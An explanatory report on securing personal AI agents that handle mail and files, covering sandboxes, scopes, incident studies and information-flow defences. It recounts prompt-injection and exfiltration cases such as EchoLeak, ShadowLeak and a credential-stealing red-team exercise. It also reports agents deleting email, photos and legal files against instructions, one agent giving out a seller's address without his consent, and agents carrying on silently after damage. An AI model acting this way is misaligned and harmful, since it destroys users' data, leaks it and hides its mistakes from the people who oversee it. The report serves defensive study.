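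The harm can also spread to other accounts, since many services send password resets by email. OpenAI warns ChatGPT agent users that an attack could take a reset code from Gmail and send it to a malicious website. According to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, that agent already runs on a hosted virtual computer, so the risk remains even though the agent can't reach the user's own machine. An agent can also delete email without an attacker's involvement. TechRadar's *Here are the OpenClaw security risks you should know about* mentions a Meta employee who couldn't stop OpenClaw from deleting much of her inbox.

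The machine boundary is still worth having. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work. One step told Claude to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address, and it did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so the model had little reason to suspect it. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped the theft, by keeping the credentials file out of reach or blocking the transmission.

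### The boundaries in each arrangement

The table shows what each arrangement supplies before the owner adds anything. The entries for vendors' products describe the second half of 2026.

| Arrangement | Machine | Network | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork in the cloud | Code runs on Anthropic's servers and reaches only folders the user has connected | A proxy limits where code can connect | Connector scopes and tool settings |
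| ChatGPT's desktop app, asking for approval | The current workspace folder | The app asks before using the internet | Connector scopes and tool settings |
| OpenClaw on the main computer | The operating system's ordinary permissions | None | Whatever the credentials permit |
| OpenClaw on a spare computer | Keeps the agent off the main computer's disk | None | Whatever the credentials permit |
| OpenClaw in a container | Only the folders the owner has made available | None, unless the owner restricts it | Whatever the credentials permit |

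Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* explains that each cloud session gets its own sandbox, which Anthropic destroys when the session ends. The sandbox can't reach the user's home or company network, an advantage over a spare computer on the home Wi-Fi. The tokens for connectors never enter the sandbox, so malicious code running there can't steal them.

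These boundaries have gaps that users might not expect. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns that isolation "doesn't limit what Claude reads or does" with the access it has. The network settings don't apply to web searches or connectors. A local MCP server included in a plugin runs on the user's computer with the same permissions as any other program. When Claude controls the screen directly, it asks before using each application, but no sandbox separates it from what is on the screen.

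Working in the cloud also means that Anthropic's servers process any file Claude opens, such as a tax document in a connected folder. Some users could previously keep this work on their own computers, where code ran in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. By late November 2026, people with the newest version of Claude had no local option, according to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*. The same page notes that Claude's memory carries over between conversations and cloud tasks. Destroying the sandbox therefore wouldn't remove a false statement that an attacker had inserted into that memory.

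OpenAI's desktop app does its work on the user's machine. *权限*, the Chinese edition of OpenAI's page on permissions, recommends a mode for most tasks in which the app can edit files and run routine commands in the current workspace. The app asks before going further, unless the user has switched to full access. Connectors need separate treatment because their actions happen outside that machine. OpenAI's March 2026 documentation for Codex, its programming agent, promised that any connector call labeled destructive would require approval, but this helps only if the tool's developer has labeled it correctly.

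A vendor can build an account boundary into its sandbox. In the web version of Claude Code, the sandbox holds a limited credential that works only with a proxy. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the proxy checks the agent's request, for example to confirm that it changes only the agreed branch of a project, then attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub. A similar proxy for Gmail could enforce rules like Progent's, but OpenClaw's owner would have to build or find one.

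Real sandboxes are imperfect, and users can rarely tell how imperfect. Willison (2026), in *How we contain Claude across products*, a comment on Anthropic's article of the same name, complained that few makers of sandboxes document them well enough for outsiders to know how far to trust them, and praised Anthropic for documenting its own. Anthropic found that widely used isolation software held up while its own components failed. That should worry an owner who plans to assemble a sandbox at home, but it is also a reason to use standard components.

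### 290 reports of damaged and leaked files

An agent can damage the folders inside a sandbox even when the sandbox's boundary holds. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the US government's database of software vulnerabilities. The reports cover 13 products, mainly Claude Code (97), Codex (61), Cursor (37), Gemini (32) and GitHub Copilot (28).

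The researchers classed 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. They identified more than one cause in many reports.

| Cause | Reports | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | 218 | Safeguards that failed (147), fixed rules that didn't suit the task (130) |
| Model | 168 | Wrong actions (130), ignored or forgotten instructions (56), prompt injection (21) |
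| User | 105 | Letting actions run without review (80), approving prompts that didn't show the effect (31) |

Prompt injection accounts for a small part of this. More often the agent misunderstood the task or did more than the user wanted. The harness appears most often because the researchers blame it for not catching these mistakes. Many harnesses, for example, inspect a command's text before running it, but different commands can have the same effect, and a command that looks harmless can have many effects.

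Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks, 42% harmed something outside the project folder, either system files (15%), the user's other files (14%) or secrets such as passwords (13%). Of the cases where the researchers knew whether the user could recover, 40% were unrecoverable, including 23% with total loss of the data. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair. In 68% of the cases where the researchers knew how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had happened.

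Nearly all of these products are vendor-built programming tools, and none of the reports the study lists mentions OpenClaw, so the study can't show whether self-hosted agents do more damage than vendors' agents. Some reports do involve the kinds of files a personal agent would handle. Cowork destroyed 110 legal documents by copying empty placeholders from iCloud, Apple's online storage, and then deleting the originals. Claude Code deleted years of teaching materials while reorganizing a folder. Codex deleted a user's photos over two days, despite written instructions to delete only inside the project.

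A programmer can often restore a lost file from Git, which records earlier versions of a project, and the researchers give this as an example of an easy recovery. Recovery may be harder for personal files such as photos and tax records, because few people keep them in Git.

The legal documents also show the limit of a folder permission. Cowork needed access to the documents to copy them, so confining it to their folder would have protected everything except the documents. Cowork now asks before it permanently deletes a file, even in its most permissive mode. That prompt would address deletions, which made up 39% of the incidents and attacks, but overwriting and other unwanted changes made up 44%. Replacing a file with an empty one loses its contents just as deleting it does.

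These figures don't give the chance that an agent will damage someone's files, because nobody counted how many tasks the agents performed. Claude Code's 97 reports don't show that it is more dangerous than Copilot, which has 28, since they may reflect how many people use it or how readily they file complaints on GitHub. Dramatic losses probably attract more posts than small ones. Losses that nobody noticed are mostly missing, so the finding that 83% of users noticed at once is weak evidence of how often agents do unseen damage. The reports are most useful as a list of what a safeguard has to withstand.

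### Undoing an agent's changes with YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues designed a file system, YoloFS, around that list. A file system is the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files, so it handles changes to them whatever command causes those changes. The name comes from "YOLO mode", in which users let an agent run without approvals.

Staging is its basic mechanism. Suppose the agent has to save a note of the plumber's invoice and overwrites last year's note by mistake. YoloFS keeps the change apart from the real folder:

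```
real folder:         plumber-2025.txt   (last year's note, unchanged)
what the agent sees: plumber-2025.txt   (the new note)
```

The agent continues as though the file had changed. At the end, the user sees a list of created, modified, renamed and deleted files. The agent can't commit its own changes. The user can commit them, which applies them to the real folder, or abort the session, which discards them.

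Snapshots do something similar within a session. After each command, YoloFS records the state of the files and shows the agent what changed. If a command did something unexpected, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another way. YoloFS also keeps the abandoned changes, so the agent can restore them if going back was a mistake, and the user can see what happened.

Staging can't help if the agent reads a secret, because text already sent to the model's provider can't be taken back. YoloFS therefore has progressive permission. Each file or folder has a rule: allow, deny, read only, ask about everything, or ask only about changes. When a program tries to open a file under an "ask" rule, YoloFS pauses the program and asks the user about that file, so the user doesn't have to predict every file the agent will need. The user can answer just for that request or make the answer permanent.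 If the user doesn't respond in time, YoloFS denies access.

The researchers first tested YoloFS on 11 small projects in which a routine command had hidden destructive effects, such as a formatting tool that deleted documents. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 projects and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, it saw the changes and accepted them, but the real files were still intact and the user could have rejected the result.

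Those three are the most informative. In one, a script copied a program's source files to a new folder and deleted the originals, and Claude took the deletion to be a normal part of the job. An agent tidying a folder of teaching materials could easily make the same judgment. The user's final review would then be the only protection, and may be a poor one if the list contains thousands of files. The projects in the test had at most 41 lines of code, which made unexpected changes easier to spot.

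The second test used 112 routine tasks, such as copying, deleting or searching for a file, to check whether the protection interfered with them.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Questions to the user per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS roughly halved the number of questions that Claude Code asked, without reducing the number of tasks it completed. Codex did as well by running commands in a sandbox and asking the user when a command needed to run outside it. But Codex shows the user the command, while YoloFS names the file that the command is trying to open, which most people would find easier to judge. YoloFS runs only on Linux, and Zhong and colleagues connected it to Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini, but not to OpenClaw.

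### Which actions in an account can be undone

YoloFS covers files on the computer, so aborting a session doesn't bring back an email the agent has sent through Gmail. Zhong and colleagues suggest that other services could take the same approach by showing an action's effects, making them reversible and asking first about those that aren't. How far this would work depends on the action.

| Action | Can the user undo it? |
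|---|---|
| Write a new draft | Yes |
| Label or archive messages | Yes, given a record of which messages changed |
| Move a message to the trash | Yes, until Gmail empties the trash |
| Delete a message permanently | Only from a backup |
| Add a filter that forwards mail | The filter can go, but forwarded messages stay with the recipient |
| Share a file | The user can stop sharing, but not recall copies |
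| Make a payment | Only if the bank or recipient returns the money |
| Send an email | No |

Several of these are reversible only in principle. If an agent archives 5,000 messages and nobody has a list of them, the owner can move any message back but may never find them all. In both designs, a harness could keep that list by recording each message's labels before changing them.

An email can be staged only before it leaves. Saving it as a draft does this, and so does the "Undo" option that some mail programs show after the user clicks send, because the program holds the message for a few seconds. Until August 2026, Claude's Gmail connector staged every message as a draft.

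Staging an email disrupts an agent's work more than staging a file, however. An agent working in YoloFS can build on a staged change as if it were real, but no one can reply to a staged email. If the user asks an agent to arrange a time with the plumber, the task stops at the first draft until the user sends it. The delay would hardly matter for the simple promise to pay on Friday, which needs no reply.

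An agent can freely take actions that leave a record and that the user can reverse, and the user can review them later. Sending, paying, permanently deleting and disclosing need a limit that applies before the agent acts, such as a narrower credential or an approval. Some reading also needs such a limit, although people tend to think of reading as harmless.

### What IMDA and Microsoft advise for OpenClaw

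In 2026, before OpenClaw version 2.0, two organizations published detailed advice on running OpenClaw, and their main recommendations strengthen different boundaries. Microsoft's Defender security team released *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) in February. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) released its *Case Study* (2026) in May, drawing on the experience of companies including Microsoft, Tencent and Grab.

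| Measure | Source | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Use a separate device or an isolated virtual or cloud machine | Both | Machine |
| Give the agent no administrator rights | Both | Machine, and account for online services |
| Restrict outgoing connections | Both | Network |
| Create accounts, tokens and data just for the agent | Both | Account |
| Keep real credentials outside the agent and add them to each request | IMDA | Account, mainly against theft |
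| Use several agents with narrow roles instead of one with full access | IMDA | Machine and account |
| Enforce human approval for irreversible actions in software | IMDA | Account |
| Check the agent's saved instructions and reinstall it regularly | Microsoft | Machine, over time |

Microsoft considers OpenClaw unsuitable to run on an ordinary personal or work computer. IMDA says a basic container may not be enough, because it shares the computer's operating system kernel and attackers sometimes escape. IMDA recommends combining isolation with network limits, separate identities and logs.

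To control network access, IMDA prefers a proxy to a list of permitted addresses, because a proxy can also inspect requests and limit how many the agent makes. It wants the proxy, the logs and the emergency stop to run where the agent can't change them. A default OpenClaw installation gives the agent a command line and no sandbox, so the agent could alter safeguards that the owner's account controls.

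**Separate accounts.** This advice protects a personal mailbox the most. The owner could open a second email account for the agent and forward the plumber's invoice to it. The agent would then hold one message instead of the whole mailbox, so an outsider who manipulated it would get only the invoice. This also works with a vendor's connector if the owner connects the second account instead of the first.

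This arrangement is less convenient, because the owner has to find the invoice before forwarding it, which is part of what the agent was for, and the plumber gets a reply from an unfamiliar address. A filter that automatically forwards messages from known businesses would save some of this work. Both organizations also advise against giving OpenClaw sensitive data, but most real mailboxes contain some. IMDA acknowledges this conflict between safety and helpfulness, and asks owners to accept the risk deliberately rather than by leaving default settings in place.

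IMDA also recommends testing the boundaries by asking the agent to do things it shouldn't be able to do. An owner might ask it to open a file outside its folder, or tell it to "clean up the folder" and check that it shows a preview and waits before deleting anything. This takes a few minutes and needs no special knowledge, unlike much of the other advice. Microsoft's advice is written for companies, and many of its instructions rely on security products that Microsoft sells and individuals seldom have.

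Microsoft treats persistence, the ways a change can survive from one run to the next, as part of security alongside the agent's credentials and tools. A separate computer doesn't address this, since a poisoned memory file on a Mac Mini is still there at the next run. Microsoft therefore recommends reinstalling regularly, and immediately after any suspicious behavior. In February it advised owners to back up OpenClaw's workspace folder, which preserves the agent's working state without its credentials. Restoring that folder would also restore any false memory in it, so the owner needs a copy from before the attack.

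Changes to online accounts remain after the machine is cleaned. IMDA notes that recovery may have to extend to online services and other systems the agent could reach. Microsoft's examples of lasting changes include new OAuth permissions, which are stored by the provider. After a compromise, a mailbox owner would have to look for unfamiliar filters, forwarding addresses and connected programs, because reinstalling OpenClaw removes none of them.

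## Control of data flows: private data and outside text in one agent

An agent that works in a mailbox reads text from its owner, whose instructions it should follow, and from everyone else who writes to that address. Narrow scopes and sandboxes limit what the agent can reach, but they do little to prevent misuse of the data within that limit. For example, a stranger's email could lead the agent to send out a bank statement that it has permission to read. Vendors and researchers have mostly tried to solve this by removing the agent's ways of sending data out, or by tracking where each piece of data came from and who may receive it.

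### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its legitimate authority for the wrong party. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and choose a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system folder, so it had permission to write there. One customer chose the file in that folder that held Tymshare's billing records, and the compiler overwrote it. The customer had no permission to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

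Phones have had the same problem. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an app that has no permission to know the phone's location but gets it through the system's settings app, which has that permission.

In the plumber errand, the outsider who sends a fake invoice is like the customer, and the agent is like the compiler. The outsider can't open the owner's bank statements, but the agent can, and Gmail checks only the agent's token.

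Hardy's compiler could have avoided the mistake by using the customer's permission for the customer's file and its own permission for the statistics, because it could distinguish the file name supplied by the customer from its own. A language model cannot reliably separate the owner's request from the stranger's email, because it receives both as one long text.

### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) gives a simple test for when this becomes dangerous. An attacker may be able to steal data from any agent that has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally in a way that could carry data out. The plumber errand needs all three, which is why Parkinson and colleagues' scheme for temporary authority would refuse the reply.

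| Property | In the plumber errand | If the owner removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | The mailbox and the tax folder | The agent can use only what the owner hands to it |
| Untrusted content | Every email from outside, including the real invoice | The agent can't read the invoice |
| Outside communication | The reply | The owner sends the reply |

Of these, the ability to reply is the easiest to give up. But removing the tool that sends email may not be enough, because an agent can send data out in less obvious ways. When it loads a web page or an image, it sends a request to someone else's server, and the requested address can contain private data. A note saved in a shared folder can also reach an outsider.

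Dividing the work among several agents doesn't necessarily help either. Ji and colleagues describe two phone apps that combine their permissions. One can read Gmail credentials and passes them to the other, which has internet access. Using several agents with narrow roles, as IMDA advises, therefore also requires limiting what those agents can pass to each other.

The trifecta mainly covers data theft. An agent that can read emails from strangers and delete files has only some of the three properties, but it can still do a lot of damage. The test also doesn't measure how likely an attack is to succeed, which depends heavily on the model. It is useful mainly because an owner can apply it without knowing anything about the model.

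### Leaks through vendors' products

Connectors with limited scopes are exposed too, as researchers showed twice in 2025.

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's mail, files and chats. The security firm Aim Security found that one email from an outsider could make Copilot leak internal data without the employee clicking on anything. The leak was possible because Copilot put the outsider's text and the company's private data in the same context, and because its answers could trigger a request to an outside server. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before the findings became public in June 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said no customers had been affected.

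ShadowLeak was a flaw in Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that gathers information and writes reports. The security firm Radware showed that when a user had connected Deep Research to Gmail, a single email could make it send personal information from the mailbox to an outside website. The request left from OpenAI's servers, so a security product on the user's computer or company network could not have detected it. OpenAI fixed the flaw that summer, and Radware published its findings in September.

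A read-only Gmail scope would not have prevented ShadowLeak, because the agent took the data from Gmail and sent it out through the web browser, which Gmail's scopes do not control. A permission that looks modest when the user grants it can still complete the trifecta when combined with others. Both cases do support the argument that a vendor can fix a flaw for everyone at once, and in both, researchers reported the flaw before any known theft.

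Similar flaws have since turned up in other products. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes an attack that the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated on Antigravity, Google's programming environment. PromptArmor used a web page that looked like technical documentation to manipulate the Gemini model into collecting credentials and code from the user's project and sending them out through a browser.

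Self-hosted agents have the same weakness. *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into phishing attacks, with user data compromised* (Fadilpašić, June 2026) reported that phishing had worked on an OpenClaw agent and exposed user data. Phishing messages deceive the reader about who is writing, and they don't need to contain anything that looks like an injected command. A message that appears to come from a colleague and asks for a customer list is an ordinary request apart from the false identity, so a filter that looks for suspicious instructions may miss it. One successful deception doesn't establish how often such messages work, or whether a vendor's agent would have done better.

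### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, removes most of the third property. OpenAI introduced it on 13 February 2026 for its Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans, and on 4 June began extending it to personal accounts and to businesses that manage their own subscriptions. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says the mode is meant for people at unusual risk, such as executives, and that most users don't need it.

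The table shows the restrictions on a personal account, according to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page.

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Only stored copies of pages, which may be out of date |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | Can't get access to the network |
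| Downloading files for analysis | Off, but the user can upload files |
| Connected apps | No live access or changes that conflict with the mode's protections |

These restrictions don't depend on the model detecting an attack. If ChatGPT follows an injected instruction to open a web address that contains private data, no live request leaves OpenAI's network.

The mode does not keep out injected instructions, which can still arrive in a stored web page or an uploaded file and distort an answer. It does not change memory, conversation sharing or network access in Codex. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reported in June that personal accounts could also keep using connectors that rely on synced data. OpenAI says that data could still leak through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques.

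With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT could probably still find the plumber's invoice if OpenAI already held a synced copy of the mailbox, but the owner would have to send the reply. That limit is reasonable for someone who mostly wants to ask questions about private documents, but it is a major drawback for someone who got an agent to deal with their mail. Lockdown Mode also leaves a risk that needs no outgoing connection. If the search finds a fake invoice, ChatGPT may report the outsider's bank details as the plumber's, and the owner may then pay the outsider.

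A personal user can turn the mode off for a single chat, which makes it more practical. But people will want to turn it off for exactly those chats in which the agent reads mail and acts on it.

In organizations, administrators choose which apps and actions remain available in Lockdown Mode. OpenAI advises them against allowing any action that changes something unless they are sure an attacker couldn't see its effect. Saving a draft that only the employee can open would meet this test, but replying to an outside address would not, because the address may be the attacker's.

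An OpenClaw owner can build something similar with a read-only mail token and a strict limit on network connections. This takes more work because the agent can contact other computers in many ways from a command line, and it can also send data out through the chat app the owner uses to give it instructions.

### Labels on data and rules for their use

Unlike Lockdown Mode, which closes a channel to all data, information-flow control blocks only the data that should not pass through it. It labels data and sets rules on where data with a given label may go. An ordinary program enforces the rules, so a misled model can't override them.

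Dorothy Denning published the mathematical basis of the method in 1976. Rajani, Garg and Rezk connect it to Hardy's story in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They formally define when a program is free of confused deputy attacks and relate this to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted input can influence how a program uses its authority.

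Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, explain how this works for agents. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted. A confidentiality label can list the people who may read the data. When the model writes something new, the harness assumes that everything in the model's context may have influenced it. The new text is untrusted if anything in the context was, and the only people who may read it are those who appear on every list. With labels that a harness might give to the owner's mail, this looks as follows:

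```
invoice               untrusted   readers {owner, plumber}
bank statement        untrusted   readers {owner, bank}
text based on both    untrusted   readers {owner}
```

The last set is the intersection of the first two. The plumber may not read the bank statement, and so may not read a text that could contain parts of it.

Two rules are enough for most tool calls, according to Kolluri and colleagues:

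- **Trusted action.** The harness allows the call if no untrusted text was in the context when the model decided on it, and if the arguments that matter are trusted as well.
- **Permitted flow.** The harness allows the agent to send data if every recipient is on the data's list of readers.

A tool that only reads needs no rule. A tool with serious consequences must satisfy the trusted-action rule, and a tool that sends data out must satisfy either rule. If a call doesn't satisfy its rule, the harness blocks it or asks the owner.

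Now suppose the agent searches for the plumber's invoice and the model reads all the results, including the outsider's fake. The injection works, and the model calls the tool to forward a bank statement to the outsider, but the statement isn't sent. The trusted-action rule blocks the call because the context contains untrusted text, and the permitted-flow rule would also block it because the outsider isn't on the statement's list.

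The legitimate reply to the plumber also fails. The context is just as untrusted for that call, and because the search returned messages from several senders, only the owner is now allowed to read anything the model writes. An agent built this way would have to ask its owner about nearly every email it sends.

### CaMeL, FIDES and PRUDENTIA

One way around this is to keep outside text away from the model that makes decisions. Willison proposed the basic arrangement in 2023 as the "Dual LLM" pattern. One model, the planner, can call tools but doesn't see untrusted text. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. The harness stores tool results in named variables, which the planner can pass along without reading their contents.

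The plumber errand could then go like this:

1. The planner reads the owner's request and calls the mail search.
2. The harness puts the results in a variable, `$mail`, and gives the planner only the name.
3. The planner asks the quarantined model to find the plumber's invoice in `$mail` and write down its date and amount. The answer goes into another variable, `$note`.
4. The planner creates a file in the tax folder with the contents of `$note`. It decided this from the owner's request alone, so the call counts as a trusted action, provided the rule doesn't demand trusted contents.
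5. The planner calls the reply tool with the text "I will pay on Friday". If the plumber's address comes from the owner's own address book, the recipient is trusted and the email goes out. If it comes from the message, the harness asks the owner to confirm it.

The outsider's instruction to forward bank statements never reaches the planner. It may corrupt the quarantined model's output, but that model can only return a bad value. A bad value can still do harm. For example, the note in the tax folder might record the outsider's bank details, and the owner might use them on Friday. The harness can trace the note to an untrusted email, but it cannot detect that the invoice is false.

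Three research systems develop this idea. They differ in how they handle requests that require the planner to know what the outside text says, such as "do what my landlord asks in today's email". A plan fixed in advance can't cover such a request.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, in which the planner writes its plan as a program. According to Kolluri and colleagues, the plan can't depend on what the tools return, so CaMeL can't choose its steps based on what the landlord's email says. FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa et al., Microsoft, 2025), lets the planner read the contents of a variable. After that, the planner's context is untrusted and the rules restrict what the planner can do.

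PRUDENTIA, by Kolluri and colleagues, builds on FIDES. The planner in FIDES isn't given the rules, so it may be blocked by them unnecessarily. PRUDENTIA gives the planner the labels and the rule for each tool, and requires it to state why it needs to open a variable and what it will do next. The planner can also ask the owner to endorse the variable's contents before it reads them. If the owner agrees, the harness relabels the text as trusted.

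Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an emailed to-do list with ten items. Endorsement lets the owner approve the email once, instead of approving ten separate actions, and the agent then carries out all ten. This saves time but makes the single decision far more important, because an owner who endorses the landlord's email without reading to the end also endorses any instruction there. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of a clear prompt to later work.

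### What protection costs in completed tasks

Kolluri and colleagues tested the approach by comparing four agents on AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks that Shi and colleagues used for Progent. The basic agent has no labels and asks a person before every consequential action. "Basic with labels" asks only when a call breaks a rule. FIDES and PRUDENTIA add the variables. The table gives results for OpenAI's o3-mini, averaged over five runs.

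| Agent | Requests to a person in completed tasks | Tasks completed with no request |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | about 17 | 59.1% |

No attack succeeded against any of the four. This result follows from the design rather than from measurement, because Kolluri and colleagues assume that people will refuse requests for harmful actions. It therefore can't be compared with Progent's 1.0%, which came from a test in which every expansion of permissions went through automatically.

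Earlier studies found that defenses of this kind reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. Kolluri and colleagues argue that those comparisons were unfair because the protected agents had to finish without any help, while the unprotected ones could take any action. If a careful owner would have wanted to approve the unprotected agent's actions anyway, labels reduce the owner's work. This argument is persuasive for an owner who checks every action, but one who has switched approvals off would notice only the lost tasks.

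The number of requests can also mislead because it covers only tasks that the agent completed, so an agent that fails more often will have fewer requests counted. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 requests and completed 73.2% of the tasks, while FIDES needed 36.8 and completed 75.7%. The small difference in completion explains little of the difference in requests.

A second test, WASP, used agents that control a browser on imitations of GitLab and Reddit. Attacks diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site. PRUDENTIA blocked every attack, never asked for human approval, and completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent in all eight comparisons. With o3-mini on Reddit, the share of tasks completed rose from 25.0% to 58.3%, because injected text no longer distracted the planner. But the only legitimate tasks were posting a comment and upvoting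 a post. These are easier than much of what people want from a mail agent, because they don't depend on what other people have written and so the planner never had to open a variable.

The o3-mini and o4-mini models date from 2025, and newer models would probably complete more tasks. The guarantee against injection would still hold with them, because it comes from the harness.

SEAgent, by Ji and colleagues, labels agents, tools and databases instead of each piece of data. It records how information moves between them and blocks forbidden paths or asks the user about them. In their tests, no attack succeeded, including attacks through stored documents and other agents. The agent completed about as many tasks as it did without protection, while an older design, IsolateGPT, lost up to 34% of its task success. SEAgent's labels are easier to set up but coarser, so a label on the whole mailbox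 can't separate the plumber's invoice from a bank statement.

Each of these guarantees depends on assumptions about the parts around the model. Kolluri et al. and Ji et al. both assume that the tools are trustworthy. PRUDENTIA does not protect against a malicious tool description, like the one in the NSA's WhatsApp example, or against the model's own mistakes. If the planner misunderstands the owner and writes to the wrong plumber, the rules allow the message because the planner's decision counts as trusted.

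**Connectors and command lines.** Like Progent's rules, information-flow control suits a mail tool better than a command line. A harness can label a message by its sender and recipients. But a command may print text from several files, so the harness would have to treat the output as both private and untrusted, and nearly every later command would need approval.

An agent that keeps memory between sessions also has to store the labels with the facts. Otherwise, in the next session, the agent would treat a false address for the accountant from a poisoned memory file as trusted data.

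### The Muse case: disclosure without an attacker

In late September 2026 Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, asked Muse, an agent Meta had released that month, to sell his keyboard, which was listed on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed on a price with a buyer, gave him Robb's address and arranged for him to come, all without Robb's knowledge. Robb was out when the buyer arrived late at night, but Muse wrote "Yep, I'm here!" from his account, according to the Associated Press article *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026). The Guardian also reviewed the messages and reported that the buyer waited about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard.

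The buyer was genuine and asked an ordinary question, so this was not an attack on Muse. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, pointed out that Robb's screenshots did not show whether Muse had gone beyond its permissions. Robb later looked into it with Meta and learned that he had chosen "always allow" for Marketplace messages. The updated article on the news site KSL adds that his address was part of a template for replies to possible buyers. He had assumed that Muse would check with him before it accepted an offer or gave out the address.

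EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that Meta's review found "no breach of privacy controls" and that, according to Robb, Meta intends to make the permission prompt clearer. Meta's finding may well be correct, but the permission covered little of what Robb cared about. He had agreed that Muse could answer questions without considering that one of the answers would bring a stranger to his door.

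The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which she set out in 2004, explains what went wrong. On this view, privacy means that information flows in ways that fit the setting in which people shared it, not that it stays secret. To judge a flow, we need to know who the information is about, what kind of information it is, who sends it, who receives it, and on what condition. For example, a doctor may pass on what a patient says about an illness to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer.

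Two flows took place in Robb's case:

| | Robb to Muse | Muse to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Robb | Robb |
| Information | Where to collect the keyboard | Where to collect the keyboard |
| Sender | Robb | Muse, writing as Robb |
| Recipient | His own agent | A stranger |
| Condition Robb had in mind | Muse uses it to handle the sale | Robb has agreed to the visit |

The second flow was wrong because it didn't meet the condition under which sellers normally give buyers their addresses. A seller normally gives out an address after deciding to let this person come at this time, and then makes sure to be at home. Permission to read the address doesn't cover that condition, and "always allow" removed the point at which Robb could have applied it.

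Labels like PRUDENTIA's would probably not have stopped Muse. Robb had put the address in a template for buyers, so a harness would reasonably have listed buyers among those allowed to see the address. The label would have needed a condition, such as "buyers, once Robb has confirmed a time".

The plumber errand could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose the owner has written "hospital, test results" in their calendar for Thursday, and the agent, trying to be polite, tells the plumber that payment will come on Friday because of the hospital visit. The plumber is the right recipient and the mail scope covers the message. The owner wrote the calendar entry, so the context is trusted, and under the trusted-action rule the harness lets the email through without checking the list of readers. That rule protects against outsiders who manipulate the agent, but not against the agent's own poor judgment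 about what to mention. A stricter harness could require every outgoing message to pass both rules, but the owner would then have to answer far more questions.

Kolluri and colleagues let PRUDENTIA ask the owner to mark untrusted text as trusted, but they deliberately gave it no way to ask for private data to be marked as shareable in general. They argue that whether it is right to share something depends on the situation, so a person should judge each message.

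A mailbox also contains other people's information. Veronica Rivera, who studies privacy at Georgia Tech, told Grantham-Philips that an agent that reads someone's inbox also reads what friends and family sent, though they may never have agreed to it. A friend who writes about a divorce expects one person to read the message. If the agent uses a connector or a remote model, another company processes the message too. Even an agent whose model runs on the owner's computer could repeat it to somebody else.

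## Approval: who decides whether an action goes ahead

Robb had told Muse it could answer Marketplace messages without asking him. In February 2026 a safety researcher at Meta told an OpenClaw agent to do nothing without her consent, and it deleted her email anyway.

The researcher was Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab. In a post that Willison reproduced, she said she had asked the agent to look through her inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and wait for her approval. The same request had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which a harness shortens a long conversation to fit the model's input. According to Yue, this removed her original instruction.

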